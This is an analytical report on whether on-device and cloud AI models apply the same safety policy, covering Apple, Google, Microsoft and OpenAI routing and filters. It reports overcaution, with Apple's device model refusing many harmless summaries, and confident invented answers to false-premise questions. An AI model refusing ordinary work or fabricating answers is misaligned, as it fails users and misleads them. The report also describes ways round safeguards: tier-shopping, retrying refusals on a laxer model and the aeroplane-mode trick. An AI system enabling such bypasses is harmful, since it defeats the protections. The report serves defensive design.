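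Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on X on 27 September that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the system could switch to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5, both designed to handle such conversations with extra care. The system routed each message separately, and any switch was temporary. Turley added that users could find out which model was active by asking ChatGPT.

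OpenAI had announced the plan on 2 September, shortly after the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued the company. In its blog post, OpenAI gave signs of acute distress as an example of a trigger and said the switch would happen whichever model the user had selected. Users complained that much milder messages triggered it too. They also objected that they had paid for one model and received another with no notice in the conversation, and that they could not turn the routing off. Some felt that OpenAI was treating adults like children.

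OpenAI had a serious reason to send a person in distress to a model it considered safer. The users' complaint about notice is still fair, because they could not tell from an announcement weeks earlier which replies came from a different model. Disclosure on request helps only people who already suspect a switch, and they have to rely on the model's own statement. OpenAI could make that statement accurate by supplying the current model's name with each message, but users could not check it.

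Unlike ChatGPT users, Siri users do not normally choose a model, so a switch does not override their choice. Apple also says its routing depends on complexity, whereas OpenAI's system checked for sensitive content.

### Should an assistant show which tier answered?

A label identifying the model that answered is most useful when something goes wrong. If an assistant gives dangerous medical advice, the vendor needs to know which model to correct, and an outside investigator needs to know which one to test. The same is true of over-refusal, since "Siri refused my question" is a weak error report if it could refer to any of several models. When the iOS 27 beta model malfunctioned, Apple had to ask developers for their exact device and chip.

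A label would also help people make privacy choices. Someone summarising notes from a therapy session might accept a worse summary if the text stayed on the phone. That person would need to see the destination before sending the request, and the log shows it only afterwards. Apple already accepts this reasoning for Google Cloud, where it asks users before sending their requests.

The argument for caution about labels is that they would help people find the more permissive tier. Someone who saw a refusal marked "server" and an answer marked "device" would know where to send the next harmful request. Without labels, that person would have to experiment, and the misleading clues would slow them down. This is a real drawback of labelling, particularly if one tier is much less safe.

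For Apple, however, hiding the tier probably adds little protection. Shortcuts already lets anyone choose the device or server model, aeroplane mode rules out the server, and the exported log shows which requests left the phone. Siri could also show where it processed an answer without letting the user choose the tier for the next one.

Hiding which tier answered does not make the permissive model stricter. People could still reach it by chance or by rewording a request. Vendors can make that model safer, or control which requests reach it, and still tell users which tier answered.

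## Apple's single safety policy across models of different sizes

To make the device model safer, Apple has to get a model with about 3 billion parameters to follow the same rules it applies to much larger models on its servers. Apple's technical reports from 2024 and 2025 and its 2026 overview explain its safety measures fairly well, but they contain few safety results, and none that show how often the device and server models treat the same request differently.

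### One taxonomy and many feature policies

Apple begins with a safety taxonomy, a list of the kinds of sensitive content that its AI features may receive or produce. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Gunter, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which presented Apple's first device and server models, describes a taxonomy of 12 categories and 51 subcategories, including graphic violence and illegal activities. Apple's second technical report (2025) gives 6 categories and 58 subcategories. Both reports name only a few examples, so it is unclear whether Apple changed its rules or only regrouped them.

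Apple decides what to block using both the taxonomy and a policy for each feature, based on the feature's purpose. Gunter and colleagues explain that a feature that works as a tool may be more permissive, while one that may generate content beyond what the user specified may need tighter limits. In every feature, Apple aims to block illegal content and to treat self-harm with special care.

Apple's single policy is one list of risks, with separate rules for each feature. For example, Writing Tools could reasonably proofread a violent scene from a novel that Image Playground would refuse to draw. Such a difference between features may be deliberate, but feature policies do not explain why the device and cloud models would treat the same request differently within one feature.

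Apple's reports do not set out the feature policies, which makes over-refusal harder to measure. An outside tester can safely assume that Apple allows a summary of a train timetable, but has to guess whether it allows a summary of a news story about a massacre.

### What the tiers share

Apple builds safety into the general training of its base models. In 2024, more than 10% of the data for the later stage of training, which teaches a model how to respond, was adversarial or dealt with safety or sensitive topics. Apple also avoids filtering the earlier training text too aggressively, because a model has to recognise harmful content to handle it properly.

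Apple then fine-tunes adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise a base model for one feature. The training data for the summarisation adapter included safety examples, partly to stop the model from following malicious instructions hidden in an email. Apple (2024) reports that this adapter avoided amplifying sensitive content in over 99% of targeted adversarial examples.

In 2025, Apple added language-specific data to the training of its guardrail models. It also keeps an overrides list of terms that need special handling, which lets it respond to a newly discovered risk before a later model fixes it. A slur on the list might bring up a warning in Writing Tools but stop Genmoji from making an image.

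Human testers then try to make the models break the rules, a practice called red teaming. Each tester receives a category from the taxonomy and a method of attack, such as slang, emojis or deliberate typos. The tester writes a request, continues the conversation for a limited number of turns if the first attempt fails, and rates how harmful the result is. In 2026, Apple said that native speakers refine this testing across the languages and regions it supports.

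| Measure | What Apple describes | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | One list for its generative features | The full list, and the policy for each feature |
| Safety training of base models | Applies to both device and server models | Whether both receive the same safety examples |
| Safety data in adapters | Varies by feature | Whether a feature that runs on both tiers gets equivalent data on each |
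| Guardrail models | Check inputs and outputs | Whether both tiers use the same filters and thresholds |
| Overrides list | Handling varies by feature | Whether both tiers use the same list and receive changes together |
| Red teaming | Covers base models and individual features | Whether testers try the same attacks on both tiers |

Apps from other developers lack one of these layers. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) points out that the Foundation Models framework exposes a general device model without Apple's summarisation adapter. The result of over 99% therefore does not apply to a news app that uses the device model to write summaries. Developers can train their own adapters, but each works with only one version of the model.

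### The violation rates from 2024

Apple's 2024 report is the only one of the three publications to give safety figures for both models. Human graders judged the answers to more than a thousand adversarial prompts. The violation rate, the share of answers that broke Apple's safety policy, was 7.5% for the device model and 6.3% for the server model. The small models Apple tested for comparison had rates between 13.6% and 51.3%, and the larger ones between 22.6% and 47.5%.

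The comparison with other companies' models probably favours Apple. Apple trained its models on adversarial examples chosen to fit its safety policy, and the graders applied that same policy to the other companies' models, which were trained under different rules.

The gap between Apple's two models is small and may not reflect a difference in willingness to help with harmful requests. The test covered harmful content, sensitive topics and factual accuracy, and a smaller model is more likely to get facts wrong. Apple had also removed easy prompts, which probably raised both models' failure rates.

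If the set had exactly 1,000 prompts, the device model broke the policy on 75 and the server model on 63. Apple did not publish how many prompts both models failed. Their results differed on 12 prompts if the device model failed every prompt that the server model did, and on 138 if they never failed the same prompt. At least one model therefore broke the policy on between 7.5% and 13.8% of the prompts. McNemar's statistic is 12² divided by the number of prompts with differing results, so it exceeds 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, only if that number is 36 or lower. Without the overlap, Apple's totals do not establish that the server model was safer.

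These figures also describe models that differ from the ones people used. According to a footnote in Apple's 2024 web post, the tested models used bfloat16, a format with 16 bits per weight. The device model on phones averaged 3.7 bits per weight. The technical report lists the same bfloat16 precision for its general tests of the trained models, which ran without adapters. Its account of the safety test does not mention guardrails. Since compression can make a small model either stricter or more permissive, the 7.5% may be too high or too low for the model on a phone.

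### Compression results from 2025

In 2025, Apple published results for both models before and after compression. The results include scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and IFEval, which measures how precisely a model follows written instructions.

| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device, before compression | 16 | 67.8 | 85.1 |
| Device, compressed | 2 | 64.4 | 82.3 |
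| Server, before compression | 16 | 80.0 | 89.1 |
| Server, compressed | 3.6 | 79.2 | 90.2 |

Compression lowered the device model's score on the knowledge test by 3.4 points and the server model's by 0.8, which widened the gap between them from 12.2 points to 14.8. On instruction following, the device model lost 2.8 points while the server model gained 1.1.

The device model lost more quality partly because Apple compressed it much further. It stores each weight in 2 bits, which allows only four values. These are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, multiplied by a scale that a group of weights shares. If the scale is 0.02, the four values are −0.03, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03, so a weight of 0.017 becomes 0.01. Apple simulated this rounding while training the device model. It compressed the server model only after training, using a format designed for computer graphics that packs 36 weights into 128 bits.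 Both models also received adapters to recover some of the lost quality.

The table has no row for safety. Apple used human and automated graders to test the models' safety on tasks such as summarising, answering questions and brainstorming, but the report gives no violation rates. Knowledge scores cannot replace those rates, because a model's refusals can change while its accuracy stays almost the same. Apple may have found that its 2-bit model followed the policy as well as the original, but it did not publish any such result.

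### What Apple published in 2026

In its June 2026 overview, Apple claims "significant progress" in aligning the models with its approach to responsible AI but gives no safety figures. Apple promised more evaluations in a technical report later that summer. Web searches did not find the report, though Apple may have released it. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, also says the 2026 models lack published benchmark results.

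In the overview's general quality results, human graders preferred the text answers of AFM 3 Core, the general device model, on 45.6% of prompts and those of its predecessor on 23.3%. For AFM 3 Cloud, the general server model, the split against its own predecessor was 64.7% to 8.7%. If the server model's handling of borderline requests improved as much as its general answers, the safety gap between the two tiers may have widened, but the graders did not test this.

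The larger device model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, runs with 1 to 4 billion active parameters. Apple sets the number for each use, and the model selects different groups of weights depending on the prompt. A safety result at 1 billion active parameters may not hold at 4 billion, so Apple would need to test every size it uses.

### An outside test of the device model

None of these publications compares how the device and cloud models, as people use them, respond to the same requests. An outside team could start from the audit by Pandey and colleagues, who asked Apple's device model and three open models of similar size to summarise the same 310 harmless texts, including emails and news articles. Apple's model refused 57 (18.4%), and the other three refused none.

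The refusals depended heavily on the task. When Pandey and colleagues asked 150 ordinary, answerable questions, Apple's model over-refused only 0.7% of the time. It refused far more often when asked to summarise a user's text, although under Apple's policy the model may be more permissive in tool-like tasks of this kind.

Some of the gap with the other models may come from Apple's guardrail. The other models ran through an online service, and the audit does not separate guardrail blocks from model refusals. The researchers also did not record the operating system version, so they cannot tie the 18.4% to a particular release.

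Pandey and colleagues also switched on Apple's permissive guardrail setting, which changed the result for only 1 of 304 texts. They conclude that a badly chosen setting was not the cause. However, the permissive setting has no effect on guided generation, which the audit used except where noted. If the summaries also used guided generation, the test could not have shown whether a relaxed guardrail helps.

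The audit did not include the server model. Apps on iOS 27 can call both models, and Pandey and colleagues have released their test items, so another team could send the same texts to both. A fair comparison would use the same output format and guardrail setting for each model, or report any differences that Apple's software makes unavoidable.

### Teaching a small model with a larger one

Vendors can bring a small model closer to a larger one through distillation, in which the small model learns from the larger model's outputs. To distil a safety policy, a vendor could proceed as follows:

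1. Collect requests that the policy allows, requests it forbids, and borderline cases.
2. Have one or more larger models write several answers to each request.
3. Select the answers that best follow the policy, using people or a scoring model.
4. Train the small model on the selected answers.
5. Test it on requests that it did not see in training.

Apple used a general version of this method in 2024. It gathered answers from a "committee" of models trained in different ways, and a scoring model picked the best answer to each prompt. Apple trained the final device model on more than a million of these answers. Gunter and colleagues found that small models benefited greatly from more prompts, whereas for larger models data quality mattered much more than quantity.

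Apple also used the server model to correct a safety-related weakness in the device model, which tended to answer questions or follow instructions contained in the texts it was summarising. The server model did not have this problem, so Apple had it summarise many such texts and added the summaries to the device model's training data. The report does not give the device model's error rate after this training.

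In 2025, Apple built distillation into an earlier stage of training. It made a larger teacher model out of the device model, then used that teacher to retrain the device model on the last 10% of its training text. This cut the cost of training the teacher by 90% and improved the device model's performance, but Apple did not report its effect on refusals. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* quotes Apple's AI vice president as calling the 2026 models "distillation-based".

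A model trained this way can also copy its teacher's errors. If the server model wrongly refuses questions about medication, the device model may learn to refuse them too. The two models would then agree more often, but users would be no better off.

Distillation also passes on a large model's answers more easily than the judgement behind them. The large model might refuse one question about a poison and answer another because the second comes from someone whose dog has eaten a slug pellet. The small model might learn only that the word "poison" often precedes a refusal. More examples can correct this for familiar situations, but the small model has less knowledge to apply to new ones.

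Models from one company can score differently on the same safety test. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gives a refusal 1 point, a partial or evasive answer 0.5, and full compliance 0. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.89 across four languages, while the larger Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on the English prompts. The two models belong to different generations, so size may not explain the difference. Haiku's score could mean that it complied fully with 11% of the requests, gave partial or evasive answers to 22%, or did some mixture of the two.

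Size alone does not explain all of the errors by Apple's device model. In another part of their audit, Pandey and colleagues asked 110 questions based on false premises, such as questions about things that do not exist. Apple's model confidently invented answers to 69% of these questions. The three models of similar size did so for between 7% and 26%, and they also refused none of the harmless summaries. A model with 3 or 4 billion parameters can evidently do better on both tests, so Apple's training and filters probably account for part of the problem.

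### Putting the same guardrail on both tiers

A vendor can use a shared guardrail even when one model has worse judgement than the other. The vendor puts the same filter, with the same threshold, around each model, and the filter blocks some of the harmful answers the models produce.

In the earlier routing example, the device model complied with 10% of harmful requests and the server model with 2%. If the filter catches 80% of harmful answers from either model, those rates fall to 2% and 0.4%. The gap between the tiers shrinks from 8 percentage points to 1.6, but the device model still gives harmful answers five times as often. If the filter is worse at recognising the device model's less fluent answers, the remaining gap will be larger.

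The filter can only block answers, so it cannot help when a model refuses a harmless request. The developer of the iOS 27 health app believed that the model itself had refused to summarise the glucose readings. If so, sharing a guardrail with the server would not have prevented the refusal. A stricter filter could even make the tiers more consistent by blocking the server model's harmless answers too.

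Keeping the filter the same on both tiers takes continuing work. If Apple adds a term to the overrides list on its servers a week before the change reaches phones, the tiers will treat that term differently until then, and for longer on phones that are offline or slow to update. Apple has not explained how it distributes changes to the list. A list of terms also doesn't account for context unless another system checks the context. For example, a person reporting racist abuse may need to repeat the abuser's slur.

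### Paired regression tests before release

A regression test checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. To check for differences between tiers, a vendor would keep a fixed set of requests and run it on both models before changing either:

1. Write separate sets of allowed and forbidden requests from the policy.
2. Run both models as users will receive them, with their compression, adapters, instructions and guardrails.
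3. Repeat each request several times.
4. Compare the results request by request, and have people review the disagreements.
5. Delay the update if disagreements exceed a limit set in advance.

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) offers a way to start the first step. The study used software to generate 25 adversarial prompts from the text of each of 10 safety policies, then gave them to 20 models. Generating 25 prompts for each of Apple's 58 subcategories would produce 1,450 prompts. Running each prompt five times on both the device and cloud models would produce 14,500 answers to grade in every language, not counting any harmless requests.

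A test of 25 prompts may miss a problem within a subcategory. A model that breaks the policy on 7.5% of prompts, as Apple's device model did overall in 2024, has about a 14% chance of passing all 25 if the prompts are independent. Apple would need more prompts for the subcategories where a failure could do the most harm.

The vendor also has to compare each new model with both its predecessor and the other tier. For example, a server model might refuse none of 100 harmless requests while the device model refuses 5. If the vendor accepts any update that adds no more than three refusals, four device updates that each add two will all pass, and the device model will then refuse 13 of the 100 requests.

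People who have not updated their phones may still use an older device model, and Apple's documentation lists three versions. Pairing these with AFM 3 Cloud and AFM 3 Cloud Pro makes six combinations, not counting the larger device model. Apple could prioritize the combinations that most people use, but it would still need to test every combination before a server update reached older phones.

Apple does not describe a release test that compares its tiers in this way. Meta has already published safety results by model size in *Llama 2* (2023), which reports each chat model's violation rate on roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts, based on human ratings. A vendor could also publish how often its models disagreed without revealing the prompts, which it might want to keep secret so that nobody could train a model to pass the test.

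### Whether both tiers should give the same outcome

Two models can each follow the same policy as well as they are able to and still disagree. If 50 of 1,000 ambiguous requests are harmful, a device model that cannot tell which ones must either refuse them all, including the 950 legitimate ones, or answer them all, including the 50 harmful ones. Refusing is better if the policy treats one harmful answer as worse than 19 wrongful refusals.

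Now suppose the server model classifies 90% of both groups correctly. It answers 855 of the harmless requests and 5 of the harmful ones. If the device model refuses everything, the two models disagree on 860 of the 1,000 requests, even though the same weights for harm and wrongful refusal apply to both. Making the server model refuse everything too would remove the disagreement, but users would lose 855 useful answers. Making the device model answer everything would put more people at risk.

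This is a good argument for stricter rules on a model that cannot judge context, but only where it has shown that weakness. It does not justify refusing to summarise ordinary emails, which similar models summarised without refusing. Stricter rules on the device also particularly affect people who use the on-device model for privacy or because they have no connection.

One argument for stricter rules on the server model is that it can do more with a harmful request. A small model might give a vague description of how to break into an account, while a large one could write working software or use tools to carry out part of the attack. A vendor could therefore let the small model discuss subjects that it restricts on the large one. But weaker answers are not always safer, since a device model that confidently gives a wrong medicine dose can do more harm than a server model that gives the correct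 one.

Users can reasonably expect consistency because Apple presents these models as one assistant. Someone whose request is refused on Monday and answered on Tuesday may conclude that the rules are arbitrary, or that rewording the request made it acceptable. People can understand why a drawing feature has different rules from a proofreading feature, but they cannot make sense of a difference between two models they do not know they are using.

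The best compromise is to require the device and server models to make the same decision on clear cases and allow some difference on ambiguous ones. Both should answer plainly harmless requests and refuse plainly forbidden ones, though the server model may explain its answers better. When the device model cannot judge a request, it can ask what the user needs the information for, or the assistant can send the request to the server with the user's permission. Either is more useful than a refusal that implies the user has done something wrong.

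Apple could start with illegal content and self-harm, which it already treats as exceptions to its feature-by-feature approach, and allow far fewer disagreements between the device and cloud models on those subjects than on the rest of the taxonomy. For self-harm, the test should also check that both models offer the same crisis support.

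## Safety settings for apps that combine device and cloud models

Apple can test its own device and server models against one policy. A developer who combines a device model with a cloud service may have to work with two sets of filters, and often writes the code that controls when the app switches between the models. Google, Microsoft and Apple all document ways to combine device and cloud models, but they give developers different control over safety.

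A note-taking app might have a Summarise button that uses the device model when it is available and the cloud model otherwise. Firebase (2025), Google's platform for app developers, suggests a very similar app for summarising personal notes, emails or articles. A history student might use the button on notes from a lecture on the Holocaust.

### Google: Gemini Nano with Gemini in the cloud

Google's device model for Android is Gemini Nano, and Firebase can pair it with a larger Gemini model in the cloud. The developer picks one of four modes, which Firebase's *Configuration options for hybrid experiences in Android apps* describes as follows:

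| Mode | First choice | When the other tier answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer on-device | Device | The device model is unavailable or does not support that type of request |
| Only on-device | Device | Never; the app gets an error |
| Prefer in-cloud | Cloud | The phone is offline |
| Only in-cloud | Cloud | Never; the app gets an error |

The note app would use the first mode, so its users' phones largely determine which model they get. AI Engineer (2026) lists the Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 generations and some phones from other makers as able to run Nano. Owners of older phones always get the cloud model. Even two phones that run Nano may have different versions, because Android selects the version that suits the device.

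The tier can also change on a single phone. Luciq, which sells monitoring tools for mobile apps, reports that Android limits how many requests an app can send to Nano at once and in a day. If Firebase treats a request over the limit as a sign that the model is unavailable, the app will switch to the cloud after heavy use. The Android tools were still experimental when Google (2026) presented them in April, and at the time its device models specialised in single requests rather than conversations. A student who asks for a shorter version of a summary might therefore get it from the cloud model.

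Firebase labels each response it returns to the app "on device" or "in cloud", depending on which tier answered. The developer can show this label to the user, but Siri users have no such label.

The modes are based on availability, connection and type of request, not risk. Developers can write their own routing instead, and Google's *Hybrid inference* suggests basing it on network delay, battery level, processor load or the complexity of the request. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, uses custom routing for proofreading and rewriting. The Korean company Kakao Mobility uses it to extract names, addresses and phone numbers from messages about parcels. A developer could add a check for risky requests, but Google's suggestions do not include one.

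The developer configures the cloud and device models separately. For the cloud model, the Gemini API has filters with adjustable thresholds for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Each threshold depends on how likely the text is to be unsafe, not on how severe the harm would be. Firebase's settings for the device model cover answer length, randomness and the choice of model, but not safety. Nano may still have its own filters, but a developer who makes the cloud filters stricter cannot use these settings to do the same on the phone.

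Suppose the developer knows that many users are teenagers and sets the cloud's hate-speech filter to its strictest level. A student with a Pixel 10 taps Summarise on a note that quotes Nazi propaganda, and Nano writes the summary. Her classmate does the same in the app on an older phone, so the note goes to the cloud, where the filter detects a small chance of hate speech in the quotations and blocks the note. Firebase's settings allow this outcome, though no published test shows how often it happens.

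### Microsoft: one set of categories, two sets of settings

Windows has a local language model called Phi Silica, with 3.8 billion parameters. Microsoft built it for Copilot+ PCs, which have an AI chip, and later extended it to some other PCs with suitable graphics cards. Microsoft says moderation works identically on both kinds of hardware. It suggests that developers who need fast responses consider falling back on the cloud "with user consent", but they have to build the switch to the cloud themselves.

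The model's availability also varies. On PCs without the AI chip, Windows downloads it on demand and the user can remove it. According to Microsoft's *Get started with Phi Silica*, the model is not available in China, so the note app would depend on the cloud there regardless of hardware.

The local filters cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft lets developers set a level for each category, separately for the user's prompt and the model's answer. The default is medium, and no setting lets through the most severe content. Microsoft warns that the filters may sometimes block harmless text on sensitive topics, but publishes no figures on how often this happens.

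Microsoft Foundry, the company's cloud service for building AI apps, uses the same four categories. It also offers checks that the local guide does not list, such as one that detects attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. Only approved customers can turn off the main filters.

The cloud default is also medium, but the two settings may not block the same content. According to Microsoft, medium is the lowest severity that the default cloud filter blocks. On a PC, the developer sets the highest severity that the filter allows, so the name suggests that medium content gets through. However, the PC's medium setting returns content from level 0 to level 3, which may not include medium content. The local filters follow the design of Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's cloud classifier, which counts levels 2 and 3 as low on its full scale of 0 to 7. If the PC uses that scale, the two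 defaults match. Whether it does is unclear from the local guide, which also describes level 3 as both allowed and blocked.

The difference could affect whether the history notes are summarised. Microsoft classes historical references to genocide and the Holocaust as medium violence, even when the text does not endorse or glorify them. It also classes violent terms in educational and historical contexts as safe, so a lecture note could fall under either definition. If the classifier rates the note as medium, the cloud's default filter blocks it, but a Copilot+ PC would summarise it if the local default allows medium content.

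Microsoft's labels could also lead a developer to choose the opposite of what they want. In the cloud documentation, Microsoft calls the "Low" threshold the least restrictive, although it flags everything from low severity upwards, and "High" the most restrictive, although it flags only the most severe content. The documentation and the settings screen contradicted each other about which setting would allow severe content. Kumar (2025), a customer whose content the filter was blocking, still could not establish which was right after four hours with Microsoft's support staff.

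A stricter setting can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Microsoft's definition of low-severity self-harm content includes personal accounts of seeking professional help. If the note app blocks all content rated low severity or higher, someone who writes about a first appointment with a therapist may not be able to summarise the entry.

#### What the app receives

When the local filter blocks a note, the app gets an empty answer and a status showing whether the prompt or the answer was blocked. An app that does not check the status will show a blank summary. The cloud service uses different signals. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a blocked prompt produces an error, while a blocked answer arrives as a normal response with "content_filter" as the reason it ended. If the answer arrives in pieces, the user may see the start of a summary before the filter stops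 it.

The cloud service can also return an unchecked answer if the filter is down or too slow, in which case Microsoft adds an error message to the filter results. The assistant could therefore summarize a note that the filter blocked yesterday, even if nobody has changed the settings.

#### A new local model

In November, Al-Joundi (2026) announced in *Microsoft Aion Instruct* that a smaller model with 2.3 billion parameters will replace Phi Silica. Microsoft aims to bring it to all supported Windows users in late January. Most developers will not have to do anything, but Al-Joundi advises those who rely on Phi Silica's specific behaviour to test their apps, because the new model behaves differently.

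The new model also accepts about 32,000 tokens of input, compared with 3,500 for Phi Silica. Lecture notes of 10,000 words are too long for Phi Silica, so the note app has to send them to the cloud. After the update, the PC could process the same notes locally, under different filters. Users could see more or fewer blocked summaries as a result, even if Microsoft changed neither set of filters.

### Apple: developer access to Private Cloud Compute

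Apple opened its server model to other companies' apps in June 2026. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Major AI and Developer Tool Updates* (2026) reports that access is free for developers with fewer than two million first-time App Store downloads. Developers must apply, and each user has a daily limit, which a paid iCloud+ subscription can raise.

Private Cloud Compute works only on devices that support Apple Intelligence, as Crosley points out, so the note app can't use it on iPhones too old for the device model. It is useful mainly when a note is too long for the device model or needs more reasoning. To support older phones, the developer needs another company's cloud model.

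Apps can call Claude and Gemini through the same framework, but Apple's privacy guarantees for Private Cloud Compute do not cover those models. The developer has to read the terms of whichever company provides the model and disclose where the data goes. Each model also has its own training and possibly its own filters, so an app that uses Apple's device model, Apple's server model and Claude could handle the same note in three different ways.

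Apple says that users who hit its server model's rate limit can try again later, but those who reach the daily quota have to wait until it resets or pay for a higher one. Apps can check the quota before sending a request, but this check may not be enough. In *What signal should drive fallback for PrivateCloudComputeLanguageModel?*, a developer reports taking 1,517 readings in one day on a beta of macOS 27. All of them showed usage below the limit, even while the server was rejecting requests. If other apps have the same problem, they will need to respond to the error they get when a request is rejected.

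It is unclear whether Apple applies the same guardrails to both models. The permissive setting applies only to the device model. The framework's shared error types do not show that the guardrails are the same, because models with different filters can return the same error.

The history notes could therefore be summarised on the device with the permissive setting, yet blocked on the server, as in the shipwreck tests.

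Apple offers little public guidance on dividing requests by risk. In the forum thread *Hybrid assistant architecture (on-device model + server tools)*, a developer asked which tasks Apple recommends giving to the device model, including those with privacy-sensitive context, and which to tools on a server. The question had no reply as of June 2026. Apple advises developers to choose between models based on data and provides an evaluation tool to help them do so. The note app's developer could use it to run the same notes through both models and compare refusals as well as quality.

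### The three platforms compared

| | Google (Firebase on Android) | Microsoft (Windows and Foundry) | Apple (Foundation Models framework) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tier | The developer picks a mode, and Firebase applies it | The developer writes the switch | The developer picks a model and can change it during a conversation |
| Adjustable filters | Cloud: four categories. Device: no safety field in the hybrid settings | Both tiers: four categories. Cloud: further optional checks | Device: a permissive setting for some tasks. Server: no such setting |
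| What the app receives when a filter blocks | Not documented in Firebase's hybrid guide | Device: empty text and a status. Cloud: an error, or a response marked as filtered | An error |
| What happens offline | The device model answers, if the phone has one and the mode allows it | The local model still works | The device model still works |
| Whether both tiers use the same filters | Not established | Same four categories and a similar design; unclear whether the defaults match | Not established |

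On all three platforms, a model refusal can still arrive as ordinary text, so the note app might save an apology as the summary.

### What happens when an app retries every refusal

Suppose users complain about blocked notes, and the developer adds a rule that sends any refused request to the other model. The history student now gets her summary. But another user might ask the app to turn notes about a former partner into a threatening message, and the app will deliver it if either model writes it.

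Under this rule, the app refuses only what both tiers refuse. The user does not have to know there are two models, because the app finds the permissive one automatically. The rule also undermines the developer's settings. If the cloud filter is strict and the local filter is lax, the app retries every request the cloud blocks, using the lax filter.

The order of the tiers affects what the developer gains from retrying. With the error rates from the earlier routing example, 100 harmful requests out of 10,000 and independent errors, the results are:

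| Design | Harmless requests answered, out of 9,900 | Harmful requests answered, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Device model only | 8,910 | 10 |
| Server model only | 9,405 | 2 |
| Either model first, with refusals retried on the other | About 9,850 | 11.8 |

An app that starts with the device model and retries refusals on the server gives about 940 more harmless answers and 1.8 more harmful ones. An app that starts with the server model and retries refusals on the device gives about 445 more harmless answers, and harmful answers rise from 2 to 11.8. For each additional harmful answer, the first app gives about 520 more harmless ones and the second about 45.

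These figures probably make retries look better than they are, because real models' errors tend to overlap. Retries to the server also reduce privacy, because the app would send 1,080 refused requests to the cloud, 990 of them harmless, and many could come from private notes.

Adding models makes the problem worse. If the developer adds a third model that answers 2% of harmful requests, and the app tries each model in turn until one answers, the share of these requests that get answered rises to 13.6%.

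### A safer fallback

The app should change tiers because a model is unavailable or cannot do the task, and not because it refused. That requires the developer to sort failures by cause:

| What happened | What the app should do |
|---|---|
| The device model is missing, busy or over its limit | Use the cloud model, if the user has agreed |
| The note is too long for the device model | Use the cloud model, if the user has agreed |
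| The phone is offline | Use the device model, or wait for a connection |
| A filter blocked the note or the model refused | Stop and tell the user |
| The cloud filter did not run | Hold back the answer and try again later |
| The cause is unknown | Treat it as a refusal |

The last rule will stop some harmless requests when software fails in an unexpected way. This is reasonable, because without the rule an unrecognised safety error could trigger a retry.

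If the app stopped after every refusal, the history student would still have no summary, so the developer should first reduce unnecessary blocks. For a history app in Microsoft's cloud, that could mean allowing violence rated medium while keeping stricter limits on other categories. Because the labels are confusing, the developer should test the setting with real examples before release and run the same examples through the device model. Any check the app adds should run before either model receives the note.

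If too many harmless notes still fail, the app could offer to have the server model review a failed note once. The developer would first need evidence that, on the app's own tasks, the server model refuses fewer harmless requests and allows fewer harmful ones. The user would have to agree before the note left the device, and the server's decision would be final. If the server refuses a request, the app should never send it back to a more permissive device model.

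In Google's "prefer in-cloud" mode, a user can get round this last rule by switching on aeroplane mode after the cloud model refuses a request, then tapping Summarise again to get an answer from Nano. The app can prevent this by storing the refusal and applying it offline, although a user could still get round that by rewording the note.
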